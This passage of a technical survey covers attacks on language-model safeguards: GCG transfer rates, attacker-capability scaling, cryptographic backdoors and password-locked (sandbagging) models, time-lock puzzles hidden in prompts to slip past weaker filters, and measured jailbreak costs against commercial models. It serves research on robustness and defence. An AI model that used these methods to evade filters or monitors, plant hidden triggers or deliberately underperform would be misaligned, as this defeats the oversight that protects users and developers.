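Standard GCG did considerably better in Xiao and colleagues' tests, where it ran for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B. Its suffixes worked on an average of 53% of requests across seven other models, ranging from 6% on Gemma-7B to 79% on Mistral-7B. Their broader search raised the average to 70%, but the rate on Gemma-7B rose only to 7%. Every prompt in these tests also contained a fixed instruction about how to begin the reply, so the suffixes may not account for all of the success.

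These transfer rates vary too much for a single figure to be informative. A provider can't assume its model will be as hard to attack as Claude 2 was in 2023, and an attacker can't count on a suffix working as often on one model as it did on another.

### The capability gap

Rewriting attacks can work directly on a closed model, but their success depends on how capable the attacker model is. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested this on more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

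The success rate follows an S-shaped curve as the capability gap changes, with each equal step in the attacker's favor multiplying the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose an attacker succeeds half the time against an equally capable target, and each step multiplies the odds by four. An attacker one step ahead then succeeds 80% of the time, while an attacker one step behind succeeds 20% of the time and an attacker three steps behind about 1.5%.

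If the pattern holds, an attacker who keeps using the same model will succeed less and less often as targets improve. The same may apply to human testers, whose abilities don't grow with each new generation of models. But an attacker can switch to a newer model too, so the risk to a developer depends on the gap in capability between its own model and the most capable one that will help with an attack. Openly released models are a particular concern because an attacker can remove their refusals, for example by editing out the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified.

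GCG doesn't use an attacker model, so this kind of gap doesn't limit it directly. More capable AI can still help with the search, as the agents in *Claudini* did by writing better algorithms.

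## Hiding a behaviour behind a cryptographic lock

The attacks compared so far exploit structure that training happened to leave in the model. A developer could instead hide a behaviour in the model behind a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, so that anyone searching for the behaviour would have to solve that problem.

### Computational security

Cryptographers call a system secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of success. They don't require attacks to be impossible, because an attacker with unlimited time can try every key. The defender picks a security parameter *n*, such as the length of a key in bits. An efficient attacker runs in time polynomial in *n* and may make random choices. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a chance as negligible if, for every polynomial *p*, it is below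 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough.

For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and *n*⁻¹⁰ is not. At *n* = 128 both are tiny, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ and 8 × 10⁻²². Doubling *n* cuts 2⁻ⁿ to about 10⁻⁷⁷ but divides *n*⁻¹⁰ by only 1,024, a drop an attacker could offset with 1,024 times as many tries.

An attacker's chance of success is averaged over the random choice of key, so the lock must use a problem that is hard on average. Nobody has proved that any suitable problem is, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Cryptography therefore relies on the assumption that certain problems are hard on average.

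The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist. Password checking shows what they do. A careful website stores a hash of your password instead of the password itself. The hash is a string of fixed length that a public function *H* computes from the password. When you log in, the site hashes what you typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the stored hash and knows *H* still has to find an input that produces that hash. *H* is one-way if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding such an input when given the hash of a random input.

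The password that unlocks the behaviour has to be random. An attacker who makes a trillion guesses per second could find a password from a list of 10 million common ones within ten microseconds, but would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find a random 128-bit password.

### A model with a password

A system can combine a language model *G* that can't produce some behaviour with a model *U* that produces it on request. The system treats the first eight tokens of every prompt as a possible key *k*, computes *H*(*k*), and compares the result with a stored value *s*. If they match, *U* answers the rest of the prompt. Otherwise *G* answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 133 bits.

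Suppose someone with a full copy of the system, including *s*, had an efficient way to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. The first eight tokens of that prompt would hash to *s*, so the same search would invert *H*. If *H* is one-way and the developer chose the key at random, no efficient search can succeed, even though a working prompt exists for every request.

This implements the combination lock with 100 dials in software. Reading the weights doesn't let an attacker find the key by gradually improving a guess either. Changing one token of the key flips about half the bits of the hash, so a guess whose hash happens to match unusually many bits of *s* is no closer to the key than any other guess.

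Draguns and colleagues (2024) built locks of this kind into transformers. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. If the cryptography holds, no polynomial-time attacker can elicit the hidden behaviour, even with white-box access. The lock itself isn't fully hidden, so an inspector might still discover it.

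### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues studied how a dishonest trainer could plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in a classifier built for someone else. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly knows how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it.

The simplest version of the backdoor shows that a rare trigger needn't be hard to find. It divides the numbers in the input into *n* groups and stores a random *n*-bit string *v*. The backdoor activates if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd where *v* has a 1 and even where *v* has a 0. A given input activates it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who can read *v* in the weights needs to change the sign of at most one number per group. With *n* = 128, they can therefore activate the backdoor with at most 128 changes,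 while random sampling would almost certainly never find an input that does so.

To stop this, they replace the stored string with a digital signature scheme, in which the owner signs messages with a private key and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. They put the public key in the classifier, which treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the classifier's output.

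Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, nobody without the private key can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even if they have the weights. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help in making new ones. The password lock lacks this property, because anyone who sees the password once can reuse it with any request.

Someone who inspects the weights can still see the signature check. For a stronger guarantee, Goldwasser and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and untrained. The trainer draws these weights from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input activates the backdoor. Even someone with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish such a network from one without a backdoor.

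| Lock | Assumption | What is infeasible without the key | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a password | *H* is one-way | Finding a trigger | One leaked trigger opens everything |
| Digital signature | One-way functions exist | Finding a trigger, or making a new one from old ones | The check is visible in the weights |
| Secret direction, cosine network | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Telling whether a backdoor exists | One leaked trigger opens everything |
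| Secret direction, ReLU network | Finding a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network is hard on average | Telling whether a backdoor exists | One leaked trigger opens everything |

Eggen and colleagues point out that, for the ReLU network, the detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. They planted similar backdoors in two modern kinds of image classifier, where undetectability is conjectured but not proved.

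These results also limit what testing can establish, because a classifier in which every input has an adversarial version can be indistinguishable from a robust one, in which no input does. In that case, any efficient test that uses only the finished model and passes the robust classifier would also pass the vulnerable one.

### Why ordinary training can't install a lock

The builders of these locks wrote the secret into the weights or the random numbers used in training, whereas developers mostly teach models to refuse by training them on examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a rule can't have cryptographic protection if it enters a model only through the labels on its training examples.

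Suppose an attacker trains a model on 10,000 prompts, each labelled as a trigger or not, and the model learns a rule for recognising new triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and learn the rule equally well. If the rule were infeasible to learn, the attacker's own training would have failed.

Kaneko tested this on four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together with more examples. When the rule was as hard to learn as a lattice problem, both stayed at chance.

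By the same reasoning, refusal training can't give a model a rule about harmful requests that is cryptographically hard to learn from examples. But Kaneko's theorem applies only if the defender has a representative sample of triggers, which having the weights doesn't automatically provide. The theorem is also about reconstructing the whole rule, and leaves open how hard it is to find one prompt that works.

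In practice, ordinary training seems to hide triggers badly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic computed from the weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, it ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary.

### Getting the behaviour out without the key

A lock makes it hard to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour, but someone who holds the weights doesn't need one. In the two-model system, they can delete the comparison with *s* and send every request to *U*.

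They may not even have to find the comparison. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, including some locked behind different passwords.

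Random changes to a model's weights can weaken a lock that was trained into it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding small random numbers to the weights of a password-locked Mistral 7B improved its answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. Its answers improved in all five runs without the password, but the noise did not help when the password was present.

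These models learned their passwords from examples, so the experiments don't test a hash circuit. But a hash circuit protects only against triggering the behaviour with a prompt. The weights that produce the behaviour would still be in the model, where someone could extract or retrain them.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a lock can survive one common kind of retraining. They add one layer to a network and rewrite it so that changing any single weight leaves every output the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is then zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the network. This doesn't prevent someone from cutting out the check by hand or copying *U* into a fresh network.

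A developer could also encrypt the weights of *U* so that the key to the lock also decrypts them. Someone with a stolen copy would then have only *G* and a block of unreadable numbers. This protects the behaviour until an authorised user decrypts it on a machine that someone else controls. The developer could instead use obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Eggen and colleagues report that Kalavasis and colleagues converted general neural networks into logic circuits and used a form of obfuscation to hide backdoors in them, though only in theory.

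### From a lock to refusal

Suppose the weights stay on the provider's servers, so that attackers can only send prompts. Could a lock then replace refusal training?

The developer of the locked system can specify that it should open only for prompts whose first eight tokens hash to *s*, but nobody can write a comparable rule for harmful requests. Someone can ask how a poison works in any language and countless phrasings, and a nurse, a novelist and a murderer may all use the same wording. Villa and colleagues argue that for general-purpose systems no algorithm can define even whether an answer is correct or useful, so the developer has no formula to put into a circuit.

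The security proof also relied on *G* being unable to produce the behaviour. An ordinary aligned model has the information needed to answer many of the requests it refuses. If *G* is such a model, an attacker can ignore the lock and jailbreak *G*.

The developer might add a classifier that decides which requests need a key. The attacker then looks for a wording that the classifier misses. This is the original search problem, and the hash doesn't make it any harder.

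Alternatively, the developer could put the dangerous knowledge only in *U*. No prompt could then extract it from *G*, but everyone without a key would lose the capability. If 999 of every 1,000 questions that need the knowledge are legitimate, and the people asking them have no keys, the lock would block 999 legitimate questions for each malicious one.

Credentials for approved users could serve as the key. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a signature check beside an image classifier. Users with a valid signing key get the classifier's real predictions, and everyone else gets a substitute output. The owner can also give each user a separate set of test inputs to trace who leaked access. These guarantees hold only against attackers with black-box access.

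In a chat service, an approved biologist could sign each request, and the system would pass the signed request to *U*. Someone who intercepted a signed request could send it again but couldn't sign a different one. A provider can get much the same protection from an ordinary login on its server, without putting any cryptography into the model.

Credentials show who is asking, but not what they plan to do with the answer. An approved user may lend out the key or turn malicious. The developer still has to decide what *G* should answer for everyone else, and the lock doesn't make it any harder for those users to find a jailbreak of *G*.

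### Robustness that rests on hardness

Before chat assistants, theorists asked a similar question about classifiers, where an attacker changes a limited number of bits in an honest input to cause a wrong answer. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed problems where such changes exist but no efficient attacker can find them.

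They start with any classifier *h* that does well on honest inputs but that small changes can fool. Suppose it errs on 2% of honest inputs, and an attacker who changes 20 bits can raise this to 90%. They then create a new problem in which each input has three parts:

- the original data *x*
- a short signature of *x*, made with a private key generated for this input alone
- the matching public key, written in an error-correcting code, which lets a reader recover it even if some bits are wrong

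The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. It returns *h*(*x*) if the signature is valid and otherwise reports tampering, which counts as a failed attack.

Suppose the signature is 500 bits long, the code corrects up to 1,000 wrong bits, and the attacker can change at most 1,000 bits in total. Changing only the signature doesn't affect *x* or its correct label. Changing *x* requires a new valid signature, which the attacker can't forge efficiently. Replacing the public key with the attacker's own would take more than 1,000 changes, because the code repairs up to 1,000. An efficient attacker therefore succeeds at most 2% of the time, plus a negligible amount.

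An attacker with unlimited computing power can change 20 bits of *x* and try the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible signatures until one fits. This changes at most 520 bits, well within the limit, and succeeds 90% of the time. Adversarial inputs therefore exist, and the classifier is protected only because they are hard to compute.

The short signatures require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out the candidates that circuits of proportional size can compute, but a somewhat weaker assumption would also give short signatures.

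In a second construction by Garg and colleagues, the classifier must always give a label and can't report tampering. The correct label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it doesn't, and the input holds many copies of the signature so that an attacker can't spoil them all. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but attackers with unlimited computing power can make the classifier no better than a coin toss. However, signatures can easily protect this classifier because the correct label itself depends on whether a signature is valid.

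The main construction doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, because an attacker who writes a prompt from scratch has no honest input to stay close to. They could generate their own key pair, sign the harmful request and attach the matching public key, and the classifier would accept it. To prevent this, the developer would have to accept signatures only from approved signers, which is the same as the credential system.

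### Limits in both directions

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found conditions under which computational hardness can't protect a classifier from adversarial attacks. They prove that if an input consists of *n* independent parts and the classifier errs on some constant share of inputs, an efficient black-box attack can make it err on almost any input by changing about √*n* parts.

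Suppose a classifier takes inputs of 10,000 random bits and errs whenever more than 5,116 of them are 1s, which happens about 1% of the time. A typical input has about 5,000 1s, so changing 117 of its 0s to 1s causes an error. For 99.9% of inputs, fewer than 300 changes are enough. In this example the attacker can see which bits to change, but the theorem covers error regions of any shape.

This limit doesn't apply to Garg and colleagues' construction because a signature depends on the data it signs, so the parts of their inputs aren't independent. Words in a prompt aren't independent either, so the theorem doesn't show that jailbreaks are easy to find.

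Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some classifier, and a computer can quickly generate the inputs and check whether an attack succeeds. Then training the classifier and drawing inputs produces logical formulas that have solutions but that no efficient algorithm can solve on average. If the same argument holds for language models with an automatic judge, a training process under which jailbreaks exist but are infeasible to find would have to generate hard formulas of this kind, which ordinary refusal training is not designed to do.

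Computational hardness can also work against the defender. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task in which a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier, but algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, including the usual gradient methods, need exponentially many steps to find it. An ordinary classifier for the same task is easy to train.

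*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up the same year, gave a simpler example. The task is to tell random strings from the output of a generator built on a large number *N* = *pq*, where *p* and *q* are secret primes. An extra entry in each input reveals the answer, so an ordinary classifier can read it. If an attacker tampers with that entry, the classifier has to recognise the generator's output, which is infeasible without *p* and *q* under a standard assumption. A classifier with *p* and *q* built in can do this, but training can't find them.

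*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that the classifier with *p* and *q* is efficient only if the attacker changes very few bits, because it has to try every set of bits that might have been changed. For strings of 1,000 bits, two changes give about 500,000 sets to try and ten give more than 10²³. The paper fixes this with error-correcting codes, which let an efficient robust classifier tolerate changes to an eighth of the bits. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist.

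Degwekar and colleagues also proved that any task for which an efficient robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn would yield a one-way function. They would be very surprised if classifying natural images yielded one. They suggest that if a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient way to train it probably exists too, and nobody has found it yet. Their definition of "infeasible to learn" is strict, since it requires a single efficient attacker that defeats every efficiently trained classifier, so a natural task could still be very hard in a weaker sense.

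## Why a filter weaker than the model can be defeated

Attackers can also use cryptography to hide a request from a filter. Many services block harmful prompts by putting a small filter that needs little computing power in front of a large model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that if the filter has much less computing power than the model, there are models it can't protect. For these models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from harmless ones. The proof assumes that a certain kind of puzzle is slow to solve.

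### A puzzle with a minimum solving time

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set number of steps to solve, however many processors work on it. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known one in 1996. The maker multiplies two secret primes to get *n* = *pq*, picks a number *r*, and publishes *n*, *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solution is

*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. A solver starts with *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors barely help.

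The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, if *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* is 77 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

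Real puzzles use an *n* with hundreds of digits, so that nobody can factor it or wait for the results to repeat. If *n* has 2,048 bits and *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the maker needs a few thousand multiplications.

### Hiding the puzzle in an ordinary prompt

The attacker chooses *t* so that the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. They then encrypt the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. A filter could still block the encrypted text because it looks like gibberish, so Ball and colleagues hide it in ordinary text.

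They assume there is a program *G* that writes varied, harmless prompts like those of honest users. *G* uses random bits to choose its words. If it tosses a coin to choose between two equally likely words, anyone who knows *G* can work out the result of the toss from the word. The attacker processes the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request to look random, then uses them in place of the coin tosses. The resulting prompt reads like any other prompt from *G*.

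When the possible words aren't equally likely, a word may not reveal the random bits used to choose it. For example, *G* needs two random bits to pick a word with a probability of 3/4, and three of the four combinations give that word. The construction therefore carries the leftover uncertainty about the bits into the next choice, so that the text as a whole reveals them.

The model in the proof handles every prompt as follows:

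1. It recovers the random bits from the wording.
2. It solves the puzzle and decrypts the hidden message.
3. If the message is on a list of harmful requests, it answers that request. Otherwise it answers the prompt as written.

On nearly all prompts from *G*, this model behaves exactly like an ordinary one. A filter that blocks the attacker's prompts must also block harmless prompts from *G* at nearly the same rate. If it could separate the two kinds of prompt, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random bits without taking the time to solve it.

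The formal theorem covers only filters whose running time is well below *t*ᵋ, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and *t* were 10¹², the filter would have to take far fewer than a million steps. The filter's chance of telling the prompts apart gets closer to that of guessing as the security parameter grows, but its advantage isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. The hidden message also has to be very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which is enough to identify a request on a list but not to spell out a long new one.

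### Filters that are stronger or rewrite the prompt

A filter with enough computing power could solve the puzzle. To defeat such filters, Ball and colleagues give the model a secret key. The attacker either has the same key or uses a matching public key, which the filter may also know. No polynomial-time filter can then recognise the attacker's prompts, even one more powerful than the model. But someone has to build the key into the model, as with a backdoor.

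Some filters rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, which would usually destroy bits hidden in the choice of words. To avoid this, Ball and colleagues use a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text that the model can detect with a secret key. If the watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, the model still detects it and gives a harmful answer, but no known watermark survives all edits.

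### Filtering the replies

Filtering replies is easier than filtering prompts, because the model's output is available to check. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters applies to harm that is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

For any harmless model, one can construct a second model that hides a puzzle in the wording of its replies, and a measure of harm that stands for the replies' effects in the world. The measure solves the puzzle and counts the reply as harmful if it finds a harmful message inside. No efficient filter can tell the second model's replies from the first's, even one that runs longer than the model.

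In the main version, opening the puzzle takes exponential time, so the person who receives the reply can't open it either. Ball and colleagues note that the puzzle can be made easier but then defeats only weaker filters. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker can get plainly readable instructions for a weapon past an output filter.

| Method | Secret in the model | Filters defeated | Main assumption |
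|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle in the prompt | None | Input filters much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no shortcut without the primes |
| Shared key | The shared key | All polynomial-time input filters | One-way functions exist |
| Public key | The matching private key | All polynomial-time input filters | Public-key encryption exists |
| Puzzle in the reply | None | All efficient output filters | Repeated squaring has no shortcut, and harm depends on what the puzzle contains |

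### Is the filter really weaker?

Commercial filters are usually weaker than the models they guard. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter with about 12 billion parameters, and describes models such as GPT-5 as much larger. A very large filter would add cost and delay.

A filter as strong as the model could carry out the same decoding and read the hidden request. It would have to do this for every prompt, because a first check that used less computation couldn't identify which prompts needed decoding. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to align the filter too, and might as well use it in place of the model. A developer might still want both, since two systems trained for different jobs may fail on different prompts. The developer could also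 narrow the gap between the filter and the model by limiting how much computation the model spends on a prompt, though this would make the model worse at hard problems.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. Their theorem about input filters supports this only for safeguards that read the prompt alone.

### Would a real model do the decoding?

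Ball and colleagues admit that the model in the proof, which decodes every prompt and obeys what it finds, may be contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They also point out that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works for whatever model a company presents. A single counterexample shows that no weak filter can do this, but it doesn't show that any particular commercial model has such prompts.

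Commercial models aren't built to recover random bits from the wording of a prompt, so an attacker would have to ask for some kind of decoding, and the filter could read that request. The model would also have to answer the decoded message rather than refuse it. In the theorem, the reply to the disguised prompt has almost the same distribution as the original model's reply to the hidden request, so if the original model refuses that request, the constructed model does too. The proof therefore shows how to get past the filter, but not how to overcome refusal training.

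Practical attacks can exploit the gap between filter and model without using cryptography. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that a follow-up experiment inspired by the theorem got forbidden information from several commercial models this way.

### Is the puzzle really slow?

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut, although cryptographers have worked with it for decades. A large quantum computer could factor *n* and use the maker's shortcut. Newer puzzles based on lattice problems may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their formal proof works with these puzzles.

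### What if the system checks more than the prompt?

Commercial systems often have several safeguards, and the theorem covers only input filters. Once the model has decoded the request, its reply is as readable as if the attacker had asked openly, so an output filter is as likely to catch it as usual. If the model writes out its reasoning while decoding, the request may appear there in plain words, where a monitor could catch it.

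A detector inside the model could look for signs of the harmful request in the activations once the model has decoded it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external filters for missing this information. The theorem doesn't rule out such a detector or show that one would work. Someone who built a model to deceive could try to make the decoded request hard to recognise in the activations too. Ball and colleagues recommend that government auditors have access to a model's internals, including its weights.

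For a model that takes actions, such as running code, the system can also check each action before it happens. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a monitor that can see and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. If the ban covers deleting files, for example, the monitor can block the deletion however well the attacker disguised the request. The hard part is listing the harmful actions, since many actions are harmful only in context.

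### Do the holes always exist?

Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that they began by asking whether people can align a language model externally, without understanding how it works inside. Gluch said the answer was a resounding no. The magazine concludes that there will apparently always be a way through any filter.

Gluch's answer is right for a weak filter that has to work with every possible model. The magazine's conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which doesn't settle whether a weak filter can protect a particular model. Amer and colleagues describe the theorem more narrowly, as showing that an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does. For the model in the proof, a slow filter could solve the puzzle and block the prompt.

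### Making a prompt instead of searching for one

The attacks in earlier sections all search for a prompt by trying candidates. In this attack, the attacker calculates a prompt with a few thousand multiplications and a text generator, then submits it once. The rarity of adversarial prompts, local optima that could trap a search, and query limits therefore do not protect the model.

The model would look much like the combination lock to someone who doesn't know how it decodes prompts, because changing a word changes the hidden bits. A developer who tested the model with local search might find no small changes that bring a prompt closer to working, and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

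NIST announced Vassilev's proof in June 2026 and says it doesn't show attackers how to find new exploits. Ball and colleagues do give a method, but for a model built to follow it. Against a commercial model, the attacker has to find a task that the model can do and the filter can't. This search may be much shorter than a search through strings of tokens, because there are far fewer kinds of task. It also gets easier whenever developers improve the model without improving the filter.

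### When one attack beats every defender

The disguised prompt works against every sufficiently weak filter, including filters the attacker has never seen. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, studied when such attacks exist for classifiers. They consider any task that a circuit of size *S* can learn with an error rate of at most ε, and prove that at least one of these exists:

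- **A defence.** A defender of size about *S* trains an accurate classifier and checks incoming batches of inputs for attacks. For any attacker much smaller than √*S*, either the classifier gets at most 7ε of the batch wrong or the defender detects the attack.
- **A transferable attack.** An attacker of size *S* produces inputs that look ordinary but make every defender of size *S* err on more than 2ε of them.
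- **A watermark.** The owner of a classifier has ordinary-looking test inputs that expose copies. Anyone much smaller than √*S* who uses the classifier gets more than 2ε of them wrong, while someone with a budget of *S* can train a separate model that doesn't.

If *S* is a trillion logic gates, √*S* is a million. As a rule of thumb, Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender should use about *T*² computation against an attacker who can use *T*. This is enough if any defence exists.

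*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a simple example of a transferable attack. Each input contains one readable bit and one encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. In ordinary inputs the two bits match, so a classifier can learn to copy the readable one. The attacker sends inputs in which the bits are independent. Without the key, any efficient defender mislabels about half of these inputs and can't tell them from ordinary ones.

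They also prove that when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing budget, every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, so the watermark isn't needed as a third option.

A chat model's task is different, because a prompt can have many valid replies. Gluch and colleagues construct a task of this kind that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap is slightly smaller than quadratic. Under several cryptographic assumptions, attackers can defeat every fixed model that a defender could train for this task within a given compute limit. A defender can withstand them by doing extra computation after seeing the input, and the extra amount is only about the square root of that limit.

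## What it costs to break deployed models

To find out what it costs to break a particular commercial model, testers have to attack it and record what they spend, because theorems about filters don't give that figure. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published a large test of this kind in July 2026.

Timm and colleagues attacked the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI). They built their attacks from 67 building blocks, of which 23 can carry a harmful request on their own and the other 44 are optional additions. They drew 1,000 of the more than 10⁸ valid combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500 by hand.

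The test had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 in any one domain. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken over 2 million queries, so the researchers screened first. A candidate had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least 12 of 24 others, before they ran it on all 72. This screening misses few universal jailbreaks, since a candidate that works on 75% of requests passes the first screen 97% of the time.

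| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | Density | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert candidates | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | below 0.3% | 0 | below 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | below 0.3% | 0 | below 0.6% |

Someone drawing combinations at random would need about 16 candidates on average to break Grok 4.5 and 56 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's selection, the averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found new ones, since success rates under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of domain and vulnerable model. The expert relied on a few effective building blocks and left out others that had no effect or made a prompt worse.

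A newer model isn't always harder to break. In four of the five domains, the expert's candidates included at least as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The exception was biology, where they included ten on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5.

### The price of one jailbreak

Dividing the total spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak faces a slightly different bill. They have to pay for the failures before the first success, and then for enough queries to be sure that the success is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate this cost as roughly

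price per query × candidates tried × queries per candidate.

The attacker is assumed to screen each candidate on 8 requests and test the survivors on 103. The figure of 103 comes from a standard calculation of how many trials it takes to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%.

Screening candidate prompts before fully testing them can make an attack much cheaper. Suppose a query costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes the screen. An attacker who gives every candidate the full test needs 5,150 queries on average, or $515. With the screen, the attacker needs 875 queries on average (17.5 per candidate), or about $88.

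On this estimate, breaking Grok 4.5 costs between $102 (chemical) and $206 (cyber), and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 (chemical) and $581 (cyber). The ranking of domains depends on how costs are calculated. In FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cyber is Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found, but on the single-attacker estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search succeeded.

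The detailed results contradict the announcement's claim that the $58 attack works in every domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

None of these prices includes building the toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes, but an attacker would still have to write the software that combines and tests them. The estimate also leaves out the cost of any accounts the provider closes.

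### What a count of zero establishes

No try against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol found a universal jailbreak. After *n* tries without a success, the upper limit on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks is 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is about 0.3% for these two models. A pool of 10⁸ combinations could therefore still contain up to 300,000 of them.

The judge's mistakes could also hide working jailbreaks. In the validation sample, it missed 24% of the replies that people counted as successes. At that rate, a candidate would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the judge missed 20 of 60 successes, so even a candidate that worked every time would score only 67% on average, below the threshold. The miss rate must vary between candidates, since some did reach the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biology jailbreaks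 is weaker evidence than it looks.

Separate evidence suggests that providers guard biology more closely. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without any jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model generated anything, compared with at most 3% in each other domain.

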